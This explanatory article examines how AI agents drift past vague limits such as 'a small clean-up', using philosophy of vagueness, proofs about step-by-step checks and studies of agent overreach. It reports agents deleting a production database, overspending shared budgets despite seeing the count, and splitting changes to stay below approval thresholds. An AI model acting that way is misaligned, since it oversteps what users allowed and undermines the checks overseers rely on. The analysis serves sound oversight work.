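# How AI agents drift past vague limits such as "minimal" or "small"

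## What is incremental drift past a vague limit?

AI agents are language models that use tools to edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf, often over many steps. Users tend to limit that work with a word such as "small" or "minimal" rather than a number. Such a limit can fail through incremental drift, in which each of the agent's many steps seems to fit the instruction but the work as a whole goes well past what the user meant.

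Suppose a user asks a coding agent for "a small clean-up" of a software project with 200 files. In the first round, the agent changes three files: it deletes an unused function, corrects a misleading name and updates the file that relied on the old name. The tests pass. The agent then finds similar problems nearby and changes three more files, and it continues this way for twenty rounds, until it has changed 60 files, or 30% of the project. The user had expected perhaps ten and now has 60 to review, although a colleague who looked at any single round would call it a small clean-up.

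The model in this example only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, picks out the tool calls in that text (structured requests such as "replace line 40 of this file"), runs them and feeds back the results. It can also refuse a call. A trajectory is the full record of the run, with every step in order and its result. The context is the text the model can see at a given moment, and the harness controls what stays in it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes a fault in how Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, managed its context. Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. This made the model seem forgetful, although the fault was in the harness. In the clean-up, the trajectory at round 14 still includes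 all 39 earlier files, but the context might hold the request and the last few edits with little trace of those files.

### Vague, ambiguous and unstated limits

"Small" is vague in the sense used by philosophers and linguists, which means it has borderline cases. In a project of 200 files, a clean-up that changes three files is small and one that changes 150 is not. For some numbers in between, the user could not say whether the clean-up is small, even after a closer look at the project.

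"Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and one question settles which the speaker meant. Such a question doesn't help with "small", because the user has only one meaning in mind, and it has no sharp boundary. The agent would have to ask for something new, either a number or a list of files.

A limit can also be missing altogether. If the user says "clean up this project" and never mentions the tests or the configuration files, the doubt is about scope (what the agent may touch) rather than amount. Real requests mix the two. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 13% of the stops Claude Code makes on its own are to clarify "vague or incomplete requests". This category combines both kinds of doubt, so it doesn't show how often a word like "small" prompts a question.

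### The definition and its notation

Incremental drift past a vague limit occurs when three conditions hold in the same run:

- the limit is vague;
- each step passes when the agent, a program or a person judges it by itself;
- the total, measured from the starting point, exceeds what the user meant.

The problem is much easier when the limit is a number, such as ten, because a program can check it by counting. If a step fails its check, the run contains an ordinary violation that somebody could have caught at that step.

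Some notation makes the second and third conditions easier to compare. Write $s_0$ for the state of the project when the user gave the instruction and $s_t$ for its state after step $t$. Then $d_t$ is the size of step $t$, the distance from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$. $D_T$ is the distance from the starting point $s_0$ to the state after $T$ steps, and $B$ is the limit the user intended. Drift means that every $d_t$ looks acceptable and yet

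$$D_T > B.$$

Each round of the clean-up is one step, and distance is the number of files that differ. Every $d_t$ is 3. The limit $B$ is ten files, so the agent passes it in round four, when $D_4 = 12$, and continues for another sixteen rounds.

I set $B$ at ten for convenience. The user never fixed it, and another user might choose a different number. Suppose we can say only that the limit is somewhere from eight to fifteen files. The agent then crosses it somewhere from round three to round six, and nobody can say in which round. But 60 files is over the limit wherever it falls in that range, so the vagueness makes it much harder to tell when the agent crossed the limit than whether it had done so by the end.

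The total is not always the sum of the steps, because steps can cancel or overlap. In general

$$D_T \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T.$$

Suppose that in rounds 11 to 14 the agent edits twelve files it has already changed, and that in round 15 it restores three others to their original text. The steps still add up to 60, but only fifteen rounds reach new files. Those rounds change 45 files, three of which are later restored, so $D_{20} = 42$. A harness that added up step sizes would overstate the change to the project, while a reviewer who compared only the first and last versions would miss 18 of the file edits. In other kinds of work, later steps can't cancel earlier ones. An agent cannot unsend an email, and the total cost of twenty small payments is their sum.

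The unit of measurement also matters, because a corrected comma and a complete rewrite each count as one changed file. A model can change far more within a single file than the task needs, a habit called over-editing. How a series of acceptable steps can reach an unacceptable total is an old puzzle in philosophy, known as the sorites paradox or the paradox of the heap.

### Four failures that resemble it

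A user who comes back to 60 changed files can see that the total is too large, but several different failures could have produced it. Telling them apart requires looking at the agent's trajectory.

The simplest way to exceed a limit without drifting is to take one plainly excessive action. If the agent had changed three files in each of six rounds and then reformatted 42 files with a single command in round seven, the total would again be 60, but one $d_t$ would exceed $B$ by itself, and any competent step check would flag it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents, describes an extreme case of this, in which a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

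Forgetting, unlike incremental drift, starts from a clear limit. Suppose a user writes "change at most ten files". The agent keeps count early in the trajectory but later stops, because the instruction has dropped out of the context or the model no longer acts on it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* is one of several recent papers on such fading, which can happen even to precise rules. One way to detect a lost limit is to ask the model to restate it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this at the end of each run. If the model restates the rules of its brief with at least 80% accuracy but has broken one, the benchmark records that the model "knows but violates". An agent that has drifted incrementally would also pass this restatement test, since it can repeat "a small clean-up"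 word for word in round twenty, but the limit is too vague to establish that the agent broke it.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses "constraint drift" for a related condition in multi-agent systems, where a safety rule may remain in the prompt or summary but no longer governs the action that matters. The paper proposes keeping the rule checkable at the point of action. This is difficult with a limit like "small", because a check at that point shows only three files.

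An agent may also adopt a different goal, which shows in the direction of its steps rather than their size. By round nine, its edits make the program faster or add features, and no longer tidy anything. A goal can also change gradually, so this is easy to confuse with incremental drift. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give away goods, until it was charging nothing and the business went broke. The divergence was visible in the accumulated results but not in any single exchange. However, the agent had departed from its goal of making a profit rather than overshot an amount. In the clean-up, the agent keeps the same goal to the end, and file 60 is tidier than before.

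Knowing exploitation of loose wording is the hardest of the four to establish, because its steps may be identical to those of innocent drift and differ only in what produced them. A trajectory can contain evidence, such as reasoning in which the model notes that the user would probably object but that "small" is open to interpretation, or a large change cut into pieces that each fall just below the size at which the harness requires approval. In *LCO* (2026), a paper on safer agents, a language model reads trajectories and judges, among other things, whether the agent exploited "underspecified or ambiguous aspects of the task goal". When the recorded reasoning doesn't mention this, such a judge can only guess from the pattern of actions. Incremental drift is a form of what Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call "overeagerness",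 meaning actions that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still serving the user's goals. They contrast it with scheming, where the model pursues goals of its own.

### How long agents run unattended

An agent needs time to work through twenty rounds without anyone checking the total. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on a turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is too short for a clean-up to get far out of hand. The longest turns leave much more time for drift. Their 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

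A later Anthropic analysis, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026, in which one prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The invented clean-up would take 60 edits, or 140 actions including one reading of each file and one test run per round, so it would be rare as a single turn in interactive use. However, the analysis excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where long unattended runs seem more likely.

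Figures from OpenAI point the same way, using a different measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had the company's coding agent, Codex, running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which is possible because the heaviest users run several agents at once. These are daily totals, so they don't show how long any single run lasted, and use outside OpenAI was much lighter. Single runs can be long, though. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night when Claude Code agents took 14.6 hours to build eleven features of a phone app, one after another. Two other AI systems carefully checked each step, reviewing every feature before it was added.

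A user who stays at the keyboard can also miss drift. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but a person who approves each round of the clean-up may check twenty individual steps without checking the total. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped watching. Approving fewer steps and interrupting more often could even help limit drift, provided that users check the total when they interrupt.

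### Experiments that come close

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test all three conditions together. The nearest is probably the benchmark in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 648 tasks can be completed within bounds but also offers a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could also search a manager's mailbox. The permitted steps return details that make the forbidden one seem like a natural continuation, much as in the clean-up. The most capable of the thirteen models crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs.

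But the benchmark scores a run as drift as soon as one tool call matches an entry on a list of violations. It tests whether a sequence of steps crosses boundaries of permission, most of them set by professional norms, and does not test vague limits on amount. The same detector would find no drift in the clean-up, because no single edit of three files would be on the list.

Other studies supply one or two of the conditions:

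| Study | Vague limit? | Accumulation of steps? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* | Yes: the prompt asks for "minimal complexity" | Yes: six turns, with requests such as "Add one more component" | The drift score covers the brief's hard constraints, not whether the design stayed minimal |
| Lim and Neo | No | Barely: at most three exchanges | Each test looks for one specified behaviour, such as unlocking a protected file |
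| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, in 56 of the 695 incidents | These are incident reports without a controlled comparison, and only 13 of the 56 involve highly autonomous agents |

*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, includes a case that tests whether a model keeps track of a project's total size. A gym owner wants a simple booking page, then adds subscriptions, trainer management and analytics, and the model should notice that the whole is no longer a weekend project. One model noticed and called a halt. Another answered that a basic version was realistic "if you keep the scope very small". The user adds the steps in this case, whereas in incremental drift the agent adds them itself, with no new request to prompt it to reconsider the total.

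Experimenters could test for incremental drift directly by asking users in advance how many files "a small clean-up" may touch, letting agents work through twenty or more rounds, and showing each round by itself to people who have not seen the others. If those people approve nearly every round while $D_T$ ends far above the numbers the users gave, all three conditions hold. Comparing these agents with a second group told to "change at most ten files" would show how much of the excess comes from the vague word and how much from the length of the run.

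## Why can acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable total?

Incremental drift has two easily confused causes. The first is that a word like "small" has no sharp boundary, so no step is obviously the one at which the total stops being small. The second is that a check on a single step doesn't take the total into account, so the total can exceed even an exact limit such as \$250. Philosophers have argued about vagueness for more than two thousand years without agreeing on an answer. The second problem is much simpler, and a short proof shows what a check on single steps cannot do.

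### The sorites paradox

Philosophers usually credit the puzzle about vagueness to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, because the original example asks how many grains of wheat make one. Applied to changes, the argument runs:

1. One change is small.
2. If $n$ changes are small, then $n + 1$ changes are small.
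3. Therefore, a million changes are small.

Nothing in the reasoning looks faulty. Substituting 1 for $n$ in the second line gives two changes, substituting 2 gives three, and 999,999 such substitutions reach a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If a million changes are not small, and taking one away never makes the difference, then a single change is not small either. Depending on which version it accepted, an agent would be free to rewrite everything or barred from making even one change.

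The second line is the tolerance principle, under which one more change never turns a small total into one that is not small. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, gives an example with body weight. A man of 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce remains thin. By this reasoning, he would still be thin after 6,400 such steps, when he had gained 400 pounds. Most philosophers conclude that the tolerance principle is not true. But as Graff notes, giving it up does not solve the paradox. If one change is small and a million are not, then for some number $n$, $n$ changes are small and $n + 1$ are not. That is hard to believe of a word like "small", and a solution has to explain how there could be such a cutoff and why the principle seemed obvious.

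Two different mistakes can lead an agent to the same trajectory. In the clean-up, the agent might ask after each round only whether that round was small, and a three-file round always is. It never considers the total, so this mistake doesn't involve the sorites paradox. A more careful agent does consider the total, but it reasons that if a nine-file clean-up was small, a twelve-file one must be too, since three more files can hardly matter. Repeating this reasoning, it reaches 60 files despite keeping an accurate count. Philosophers call this the "forced march" version of the paradox, in which a speaker must classify every case in the series in turn, with no natural place to change the answer.

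### Where the argument fails, and when to stop

Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists hold that the tolerance principle is false. They think "small" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. For example, a clean-up of eleven files might be small for this project, while a clean-up of twelve is not. Williamson argues that we can't locate the boundary because it depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated to work out.

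Knowledge near a hidden sharp boundary needs a margin for error. For someone to know that a total of $n$ files is small, $n + 1$ files must also be small; otherwise the judgement is right only by luck. So an agent that adds one more file only when it knows the current total is small will never cross the boundary. An agent that adds three files at a time needs a wider margin. But an agent can't always tell whether it knows, so in practice it has to stop well before the total is no longer clearly small. Even defenders of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe such a boundary exists.

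Kit Fine applied a different theory, supervaluationism, to vagueness in 1975. He described vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" (quoted in Dinis, 2017, *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*). Speakers have never settled exactly what "small" covers, and there are many acceptable ways to settle it, called precisifications. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

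The acceptable limits for the clean-up given earlier range from eight to fifteen files. Six files, the total after round two, is small under every limit in that range. Nine files, after round three, is too many if the limit is eight but not if it is higher. Eighteen files, after round six, is too many under all of them. The tolerance principle is false here because each way of fixing the limit produces a last small number. That number differs from limit to limit, so nobody can truly say of any number that it is the boundary. To keep the clean-up definitely small, the user would need to have the agent stop after round two. If it continues to round five, the most anyone can say is that the clean-up is not definitely too large. Dinis objects that supervaluationists say little about what makes a precisification acceptable. This objection matters in practice because the range from eight to fifteen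 is itself a guess with vague ends.

Nicholas Smith, in a book of 2008, argues that truth comes in degrees. Say that "this clean-up is small" is fully true up to eight files, loses an eighth of its truth with each further file and is completely false at sixteen. At twelve files it is half true. In a common formal version of the idea, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is less than fully true by the amount of truth that drops away between its "if" part and its "then" part. Every instance of the tolerance principle between eight and sixteen files is then seven-eighths true. That is close enough to the truth to be convincing, but eight such steps in a row use up all the truth there was. (Smith's own logic differs in its details.)

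This theory resembles incremental drift more than the others do, because the loss at each step is tolerable but the losses accumulate. An agent still can't use it to decide when to stop unless somebody chooses a minimum degree, such as a half, which amounts to choosing a limit of twelve files. Critics also ask where a figure like one-eighth could come from.

Delia Graff Fara, who wrote the 1997 thesis as Delia Graff, later argued that what counts as small or tall depends on the speaker's interests at the time. The boundary is sharp at any given moment but moves as interests change. Because the boundary is sharp, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the view as a kind of epistemicism. Fara's example is a person choosing a cherry tree for a yard. When two trees are nearly the same height, telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth, especially while the person is looking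 at both, so they count as the same for present purposes. The boundary therefore never falls between the two cases being compared, and the tolerance principle seems true whenever anyone tests it. Similarly, an agent that compares changing twelve files with changing nine will see no difference, but it may judge the twelve differently if it compares them with the untouched project.

According to Diana Raffman's multiple range theory (2014), a vague word has many permissible stopping places, none better than the others. Someone going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 to 20 may stop saying "old" at 33 or at 32, and neither is a mistake, but still saying "old" at 20 would be. Raffman had earlier suggested that when speakers finally switch, they also change their minds about some of the cases just before. If that is right, a user who objects at round six may also want rounds four and five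 undone, even though they approved both at the time.

These accounts support stopping while the total is still clearly within the limit, or picking a number while recognizing that nearby numbers would have worked as well. None of them identifies a step that the agent must refuse. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell wanted to exclude vague words from logic, and a user can do the same in a single instruction by writing "at most ten files".

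### The self-torturer

Choosing a number in advance is also the usual answer to a puzzle Warren Quinn published in 1990, about what a person has reason to do rather than what a word means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, a man whom Quinn calls the self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings, then return to his current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him \$10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

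Every week he has a good reason to move up, because he will be \$10,000 richer and feel no worse. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has \$10 million and is in agony, and he would rather have stayed at 0 with nothing. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1000, so his preferences form a loop. Nobody deceived him, and he could sample the top setting every week.

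The agent in the clean-up has a similar motive. Each extra file is tidier afterwards, and three more files add little to the user's review. But the agent can usually restore a file, so it is in a better position than the self-torturer. Sending emails or spending money is closer to Quinn's case because these actions are harder to undo.

The man's weekly choice compares neighbouring settings of the current, which can miss a difference that a comparison with setting 0 would reveal. He can't tell setting 0 from setting 1, but he can tell it from setting 1000, so there must be a first setting that he can tell from 0. That setting feels the same as the one just below it when he compares the two directly, but only the higher one feels different from 0.

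Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy based a solution on evidence of this kind. Suppose the man describes each setting many times. He might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. He should conclude that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, so each move adds some pain, and eventually the money will no longer make up for it. On this view, his mistake is to ignore the small increases in pain.

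Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), reply with a case about smoking. Suppose each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer and does no cumulative damage. The five-hundredth decision is then exactly like the first, and there is no tipping point. If the chance were one in a thousand, a thousand cigarettes would carry a risk of about 63%. Standard decision theory seems to allow a person with stable preferences only two policies, smoking every time or never, although smoking a few and then quitting looks sensible. Edits to a program can have the same structure when each has a slight chance of breaking something the tests don't cover.

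### Stopping points and vague projects

Quinn proposed that the self-torturer choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and stick to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he gets there. White (2017) describes this plan-based approach as the most common response to the puzzle. Its supporters disagree about what makes a plan reasonable and why the man should not revise it along the way.

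Michael Bratman argues that the man should keep to his plan because he can expect to regret revising it. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 25. When he gets there, he should ask what will happen if he carries on. Whatever persuades him to abandon this plan would also persuade him to abandon the next one, so he can expect to go all the way to 1000 and wish he hadn't.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is too strict. If setting 26 is acceptable and the man prefers it to 25, going to 26 and stopping there does not seem irrational. A rational person who knows that the top setting is unbearable can reasonably expect to stop before it, even without a plan.

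Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. The book takes many sessions of work, but no particular session is necessary. On many afternoons the writer would rather do something else and could skip work without harm, but a writer who skipped every such afternoon would never finish. They conclude that the project requires only that the writer do enough work over the whole period. At any one moment, it permits the writer to work even when something else looks better. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality".

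The self-torturer has the vague project of living more or less free of pain. He must stop before the pain ruins his life, but he may stop at any acceptable setting, and nothing determines which one he should choose. The same analysis explains why he should take the money if someone offers him only one move. One move doesn't threaten the project, so he has no permission to refuse. Likewise, three extra files would be fine in a clean-up that ended there.

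Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on vague projects, the Self-Torturer, and the sorites*, doubts that any of this requires a new theory of rational choice. If vague projects just produce more instances of the sorites, they give no reason to abandon the standard theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated this objection. They say the self-torturer has to decide at each setting whether a little more pain is worth the money, as well as find the place where bearable pain ends. Elson argues that this defence does not extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer.

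*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, raises another doubt by suggesting that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. If more pain is always somewhat worse, there is no threshold to find, and we can only weigh the added pain against the benefit. An agent could treat files the same way, counting a little of the user's time against each one and stopping when the next fix is not worth that time. That would work well if the agent knew how much the user's time was worth, but a user who writes "small" hasn't said.

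Whether an agent will stop at all matters more to its supervisor than whether going on to setting 26 is irrational. The case against Bratman assumes a rational person who can be relied on to stop in time. We can't assume this of a language model, which favours fixing the stopping point in advance. A fixed point also lets someone else check whether the agent has stopped.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who faces the same series of choices but remembers none of the earlier ones, expects no later ones and believes his pain comes from an accidental injury. He too ends up in agony, but unlike the original self-torturer, he seems to have chosen sensibly every time, given what he knew. An agent whose context no longer includes the earlier rounds is in much the same position, and reasoning more carefully about the current round will not help it.

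### Why step checks fail even when the limit is exact

Suppose the user replaces "small" with a precise limit, "at most ten files". A program reviews each round of edits before it takes effect, but it receives only that round's edits.

An agent has changed no files in run A, and another has changed nine in run B. Both now propose identical edits to the same three files, which neither has touched. The edits would bring the total to three in run A, which is allowed, and to twelve in run B, which is not. A program that sees only the proposed edits receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. That answer will either let run B break the limit or block legitimate work in run A. Making the program more intelligent doesn't help, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two runs.

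A check that also receives the total has no such difficulty. Where steps don't overlap or cancel, it can apply the rule

$$\text{approve step } t \text{ if and only if } D_{t-1} + d_t \le B,$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is the total before the step, $d_t$ the size of the step and $B$ the limit.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general version. A decision-maker can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation it might receive, at least one action is valid in all the situations that could have produced that observation. In runs A and B, that action is to refuse. So a step check can be perfectly safe, but only by refusing every step that might break the limit in some run, however early the step comes. Heng gives the example of a team with an allowance of 20 command runs and a harness that records only whether any are left. The harness can't distinguish 10 runs left from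 1, although a request for five is acceptable only when 10 are left. It can therefore safely approve only requests for a single run. If it records the number left, it can assess every request correctly.

A harness can enforce a spending limit by storing a running sum, but a limit on changed files requires more than a count, because editing the same file twice doesn't raise the total. Suppose the agent has already changed ten files under a limit of ten and is about to edit the project's settings file. If that file is one of the ten, the edit is within the limit. Otherwise, it raises the total to eleven. The count alone doesn't show whether the file has already been changed, so the harness needs the list of changed files or a copy of the project as it was at the start.

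### Four kinds of compositional violation

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, study the same failure in business processes, such as insurance underwriting, that AI agents carry out. They define a compositional policy violation as a run in which every step satisfies its own policy but the run as a whole violates the policy that governs it. Three of the four authors list a company, RunCtrl, as their affiliation, and they propose a detector, but their definitions don't depend on it. Their examples are invented and use exact limits, so they concern how steps combine rather than vague wording.

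| Kind | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Each action is within its own limit, and nothing checks the combined amount | Three purchases of \$90 under a daily cap of \$250 |
| Threshold laundering | A check compares an amount with the limit correctly, but a later step raises the amount and nothing checks it again | Losses of \$210,000 pass a limit of \$250,000, then \$75,000 more arrives |
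| Authority creep | Steps with permission to correct or reclassify evidence together change who gets to make the decision | Four exceptions shrink to one, so the case never goes to a senior person |
| Context collapse | Each summary is faithful to the one before it, but the last supports a different decision from the original | A reviewer receives one of five important facts |

A company lets an agent buy office supplies without approval, up to \$100 per purchase and \$250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of \$90. Each passes the \$100 check, but together they cost \$270, which is over the daily limit. A check that included the day's earlier spending would have blocked the third purchase, because only \$70 of the limit was left after the first two. If the company instead lowered the cap to \$83 per purchase, three purchases would cost at most \$249, but a fourth at that price would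 break the daily limit, so the system would also have to count purchases.

In the insurance example, a check on the total exists but runs too early. The insurer's policy is to refer a customer to a manager if the customer's losses over the past five years exceed \$250,000. The first document shows \$210,000, so the check correctly sends the application for an automatic quote. A later document adds a valid claim of \$75,000, which brings losses to \$285,000. No step applies the rule to the new total, so the customer gets the quote with no manager involved. Nobody in this example is hiding anything, although the word "laundering" suggests concealment. Moving the check to the end would fix this case because the check would then cover all the losses.

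Authority creep shows why it can be pointless to look for the one step that caused the problem. Under the policy in this example, any application with three or more material exceptions must go to someone more senior, and this application starts with four. One step corrects an address and removes an exception, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy in floor area too slight to matter. The router then counts one exception and sends the application on as routine. Any one of these steps alone would have left three exceptions, enough to escalate. Whichever step ran second took the count below three, so a different order could have put the blame on a different step. Similarly, the fourth round of the clean-up takes the total past ten files only because it came fourth.

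Context collapse is the loss of information along a chain of summaries. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, three successive summaries drift from their inputs by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, each within the permitted tolerance. The last summary differs from the original by 0.19, slightly less than the sum of the steps (0.21), as can happen when the steps don't all go in the same direction. A checker at each stage can compare a summary only with the previous one, because it no longer has the original.

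### Several agents and one budget

Several agents working at once can overspend a shared budget even if each keeps a perfect record of its own spending. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each checks that spending 6 would keep its own total below 10, then spends 6, which brings their combined spending to 12.

Heng states as a proposition that when two or more agents share a budget of at least 1, two of them can each make a purchase that is valid from the same starting state and together exceed the budget. The proof is that each can spend the whole budget. Letting both agents read the shared total may not prevent this, because both will read zero if they check before either has spent anything. Somebody has to update the total between purchases or divide the budget in advance.

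Heng, of the company Tote AI, also tried this with a team of three language-model agents that shared an allowance of 20 command runs. The limit is exact, so the experiment tests accumulation alone, and it has only five trials per condition, all on one task. The teams exceeded the allowance in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When the agents could see the running count, they still exceeded it in four of five. The proof about step checks shows that a check with the total can stop an agent in time, but a model that has read the total may still continue, as most teams did here. Teams stayed within the allowance in every trial only when the harness blocked the twenty-first run.

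### When the limit itself is unsettled

Enforcing an exact limit $B$ doesn't require a theory of vagueness, but someone still has to record the total, measure it from the right starting point and compare it with $B$ before the next step takes effect.

When a limit is vague, even an accurate count may not show whether the agent has exceeded it. Suppose the harness correctly reports that the agent has changed twelve files and the user asked for "a small clean-up". If the acceptable limits run from eight to fifteen files, twelve is too many under the limits of eight to eleven but within bounds under the other four. Nothing else in the trajectory would settle the matter, because the value of $B$ is unknown. A harness that kept the total could still have stopped the clean-up long before it reached 60 files, which is too many under any of these limits.

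Kurady and colleagues run into this limit in their own approach. Whether an exception is "material" depends on a standard written in prose, so a person or a model has to interpret the word to recompute the number of exceptions. If one language model made the original judgement and another checks it, both may interpret the word the same way, and the check will find nothing wrong. Similarly, a model that considers a clean-up of 60 files "small" will approve it, even with an exact count.

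## What amounts do language models give to words such as "slightly"?

To follow an instruction to make only "small" changes, an agent has to turn the word into an amount. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (May 2026), Daniel Tabach measured how a model does this with ten similar words. Each run contained a single request, so the experiment does not test how changes accumulate over many steps.

### Ten words and one model

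Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to increase one share of a fixed total, such as the share that goes to innovation. Each request used one of ten words: "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat", "mildly", "moderately", "considerably", "substantially", "significantly", "dramatically" or "drastically". The model set the new share through a tool call, and an ordinary program then calculated the effect in dollars on a simulated system.

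One version of the task left out the current share, and the other gave one of ten starting values, such as 10%, 50% or 89%, which makes 110 different prompts. Each prompt was run 30 times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), accounting for 6,600 of the 6,620 runs. When Tabach replaced the words with exact numbers, the model reproduced them exactly, so its odd results with words don't come from trouble with the tool.

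When the prompt left out the current share, the ten words produced only five different median outputs. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%. Stronger words led to higher shares, and the outputs broadly followed the order Tabach expected, with a rank correlation of 0.845 (a perfect match would be 1). The median loss in the simulation was about \$424,000 for "moderately" and \$675,000 for "dramatically".

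A jump to 50% is a strange reading of "slightly", but the word may not have caused it. Tabach did not test a plain request to "increase innovation", and the model might have answered 50% to that too.

When the prompt included the current share, that number affected the output far more than the word did. Tabach compared the two with epsilon-squared, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of the variation in the outputs' ranks lies between groups rather than within them. It was 0.782 when the runs were grouped by starting value and 0.079 when they were grouped by word. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a share of 89% can rise by only 11 points and a share of 10% can rise by 90. But from 75%, all ten words led to 80%, even though "drastically" left room for a much larger increase.

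At 89%, the model made a small increase in every run at temperature 0 with the five weaker words, up to "moderately". With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" it declined every time, and with "dramatically" it declined in 29 runs of 30, usually explaining that the shares had to sum to 100%. With "drastically" it declined only twice and otherwise raised the share to a median of 91.2%. Tabach suggests that the model takes this word to mean "as much as possible", which it can always do. The weaker words are the troubling ones for drift, because users choose them to restrain an agent and this model never declined when given them.

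A higher temperature made the outputs more varied but did little to separate the ten words, which had six distinct medians instead of five. The starting value still had about ten times as much influence as the word.

The experiment covers one small model and one simulated domain, and it tests only increases, not decreases. Tabach based the scale of words on a standard grammar of English but did not check it with people, who may also use "marginally" and "slightly" interchangeably. The 6,620 runs are not independent observations either. At temperature 0, the model gave the same answer in all 30 runs for about three quarters of the combinations of word and starting value, so repeating them adds little information. A significance test that counts every run separately therefore overstates how certain the result is.

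### What a series of requests might do

Every run was a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The published values still allow a rough inference about repeated requests, assuming the model would respond to each one as it did to a single request from the same starting value.

Tabach gives 15%, 30% and 60% as examples of typical outputs for starting values of 10%, 25% and 50%, which are increases of 5, 5 and 10 points. From 75%, every word added 5 points. If the model also adds 5 points at the values in between, a share of 10% reaches 50% after eight requests, 60% after nine, 75% after twelve and 80% after thirteen. No single request adds more than 10 points, but the share ends at eight times its original size.

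The true path could be quicker or slower. Tabach's examples are not tied to particular words, so "slightly" may produce smaller steps than typical. From the less round starting values of 18%, 32% and 53%, the increases in the examples are larger, at 16.4, 13.6 and 9.4 points. An agent that could see its twelve earlier increases might also hold back on the thirteenth, but tests in fresh sessions can't show this.

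Under the same assumption, if the prompt never mentioned the current share, the first "slightly" would take it from 10% to 50%. That step would be far too large, but further requests would leave the share at 50%, so it would not drift afterwards. Telling the model the current value makes each step more sensible but also allows the steps to add up. The model then sees $s_{t-1}$, the state just before the step, but not the starting point $s_0$. Tabach had no condition that showed the model both.

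### How people read such words

Tabach did not give the task to people, so the results can't show that Haiku misreads "slightly". Research on how people read such words is much older. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that certain adverbs multiply the value of the adjective they modify. Suppose people rate "pleasant" at +2 and "unpleasant" at −2, with zero as neutral. If "very" multiplies by 1.25, "very pleasant" scores +2.5 and "very unpleasant" −2.5. Ratings from an earlier study by Mosier supported the idea, and Cliff returned to it in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). According to Hersh and Caramazza, words like "extremely" moved an adjective further from neutral in Mosier's data.

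The ratio between Haiku's changes for "drastically" and "slightly" varied with the starting value, so its outputs don't fit a fixed multiplier for each word. From 75%, both words produced the same five-point change.

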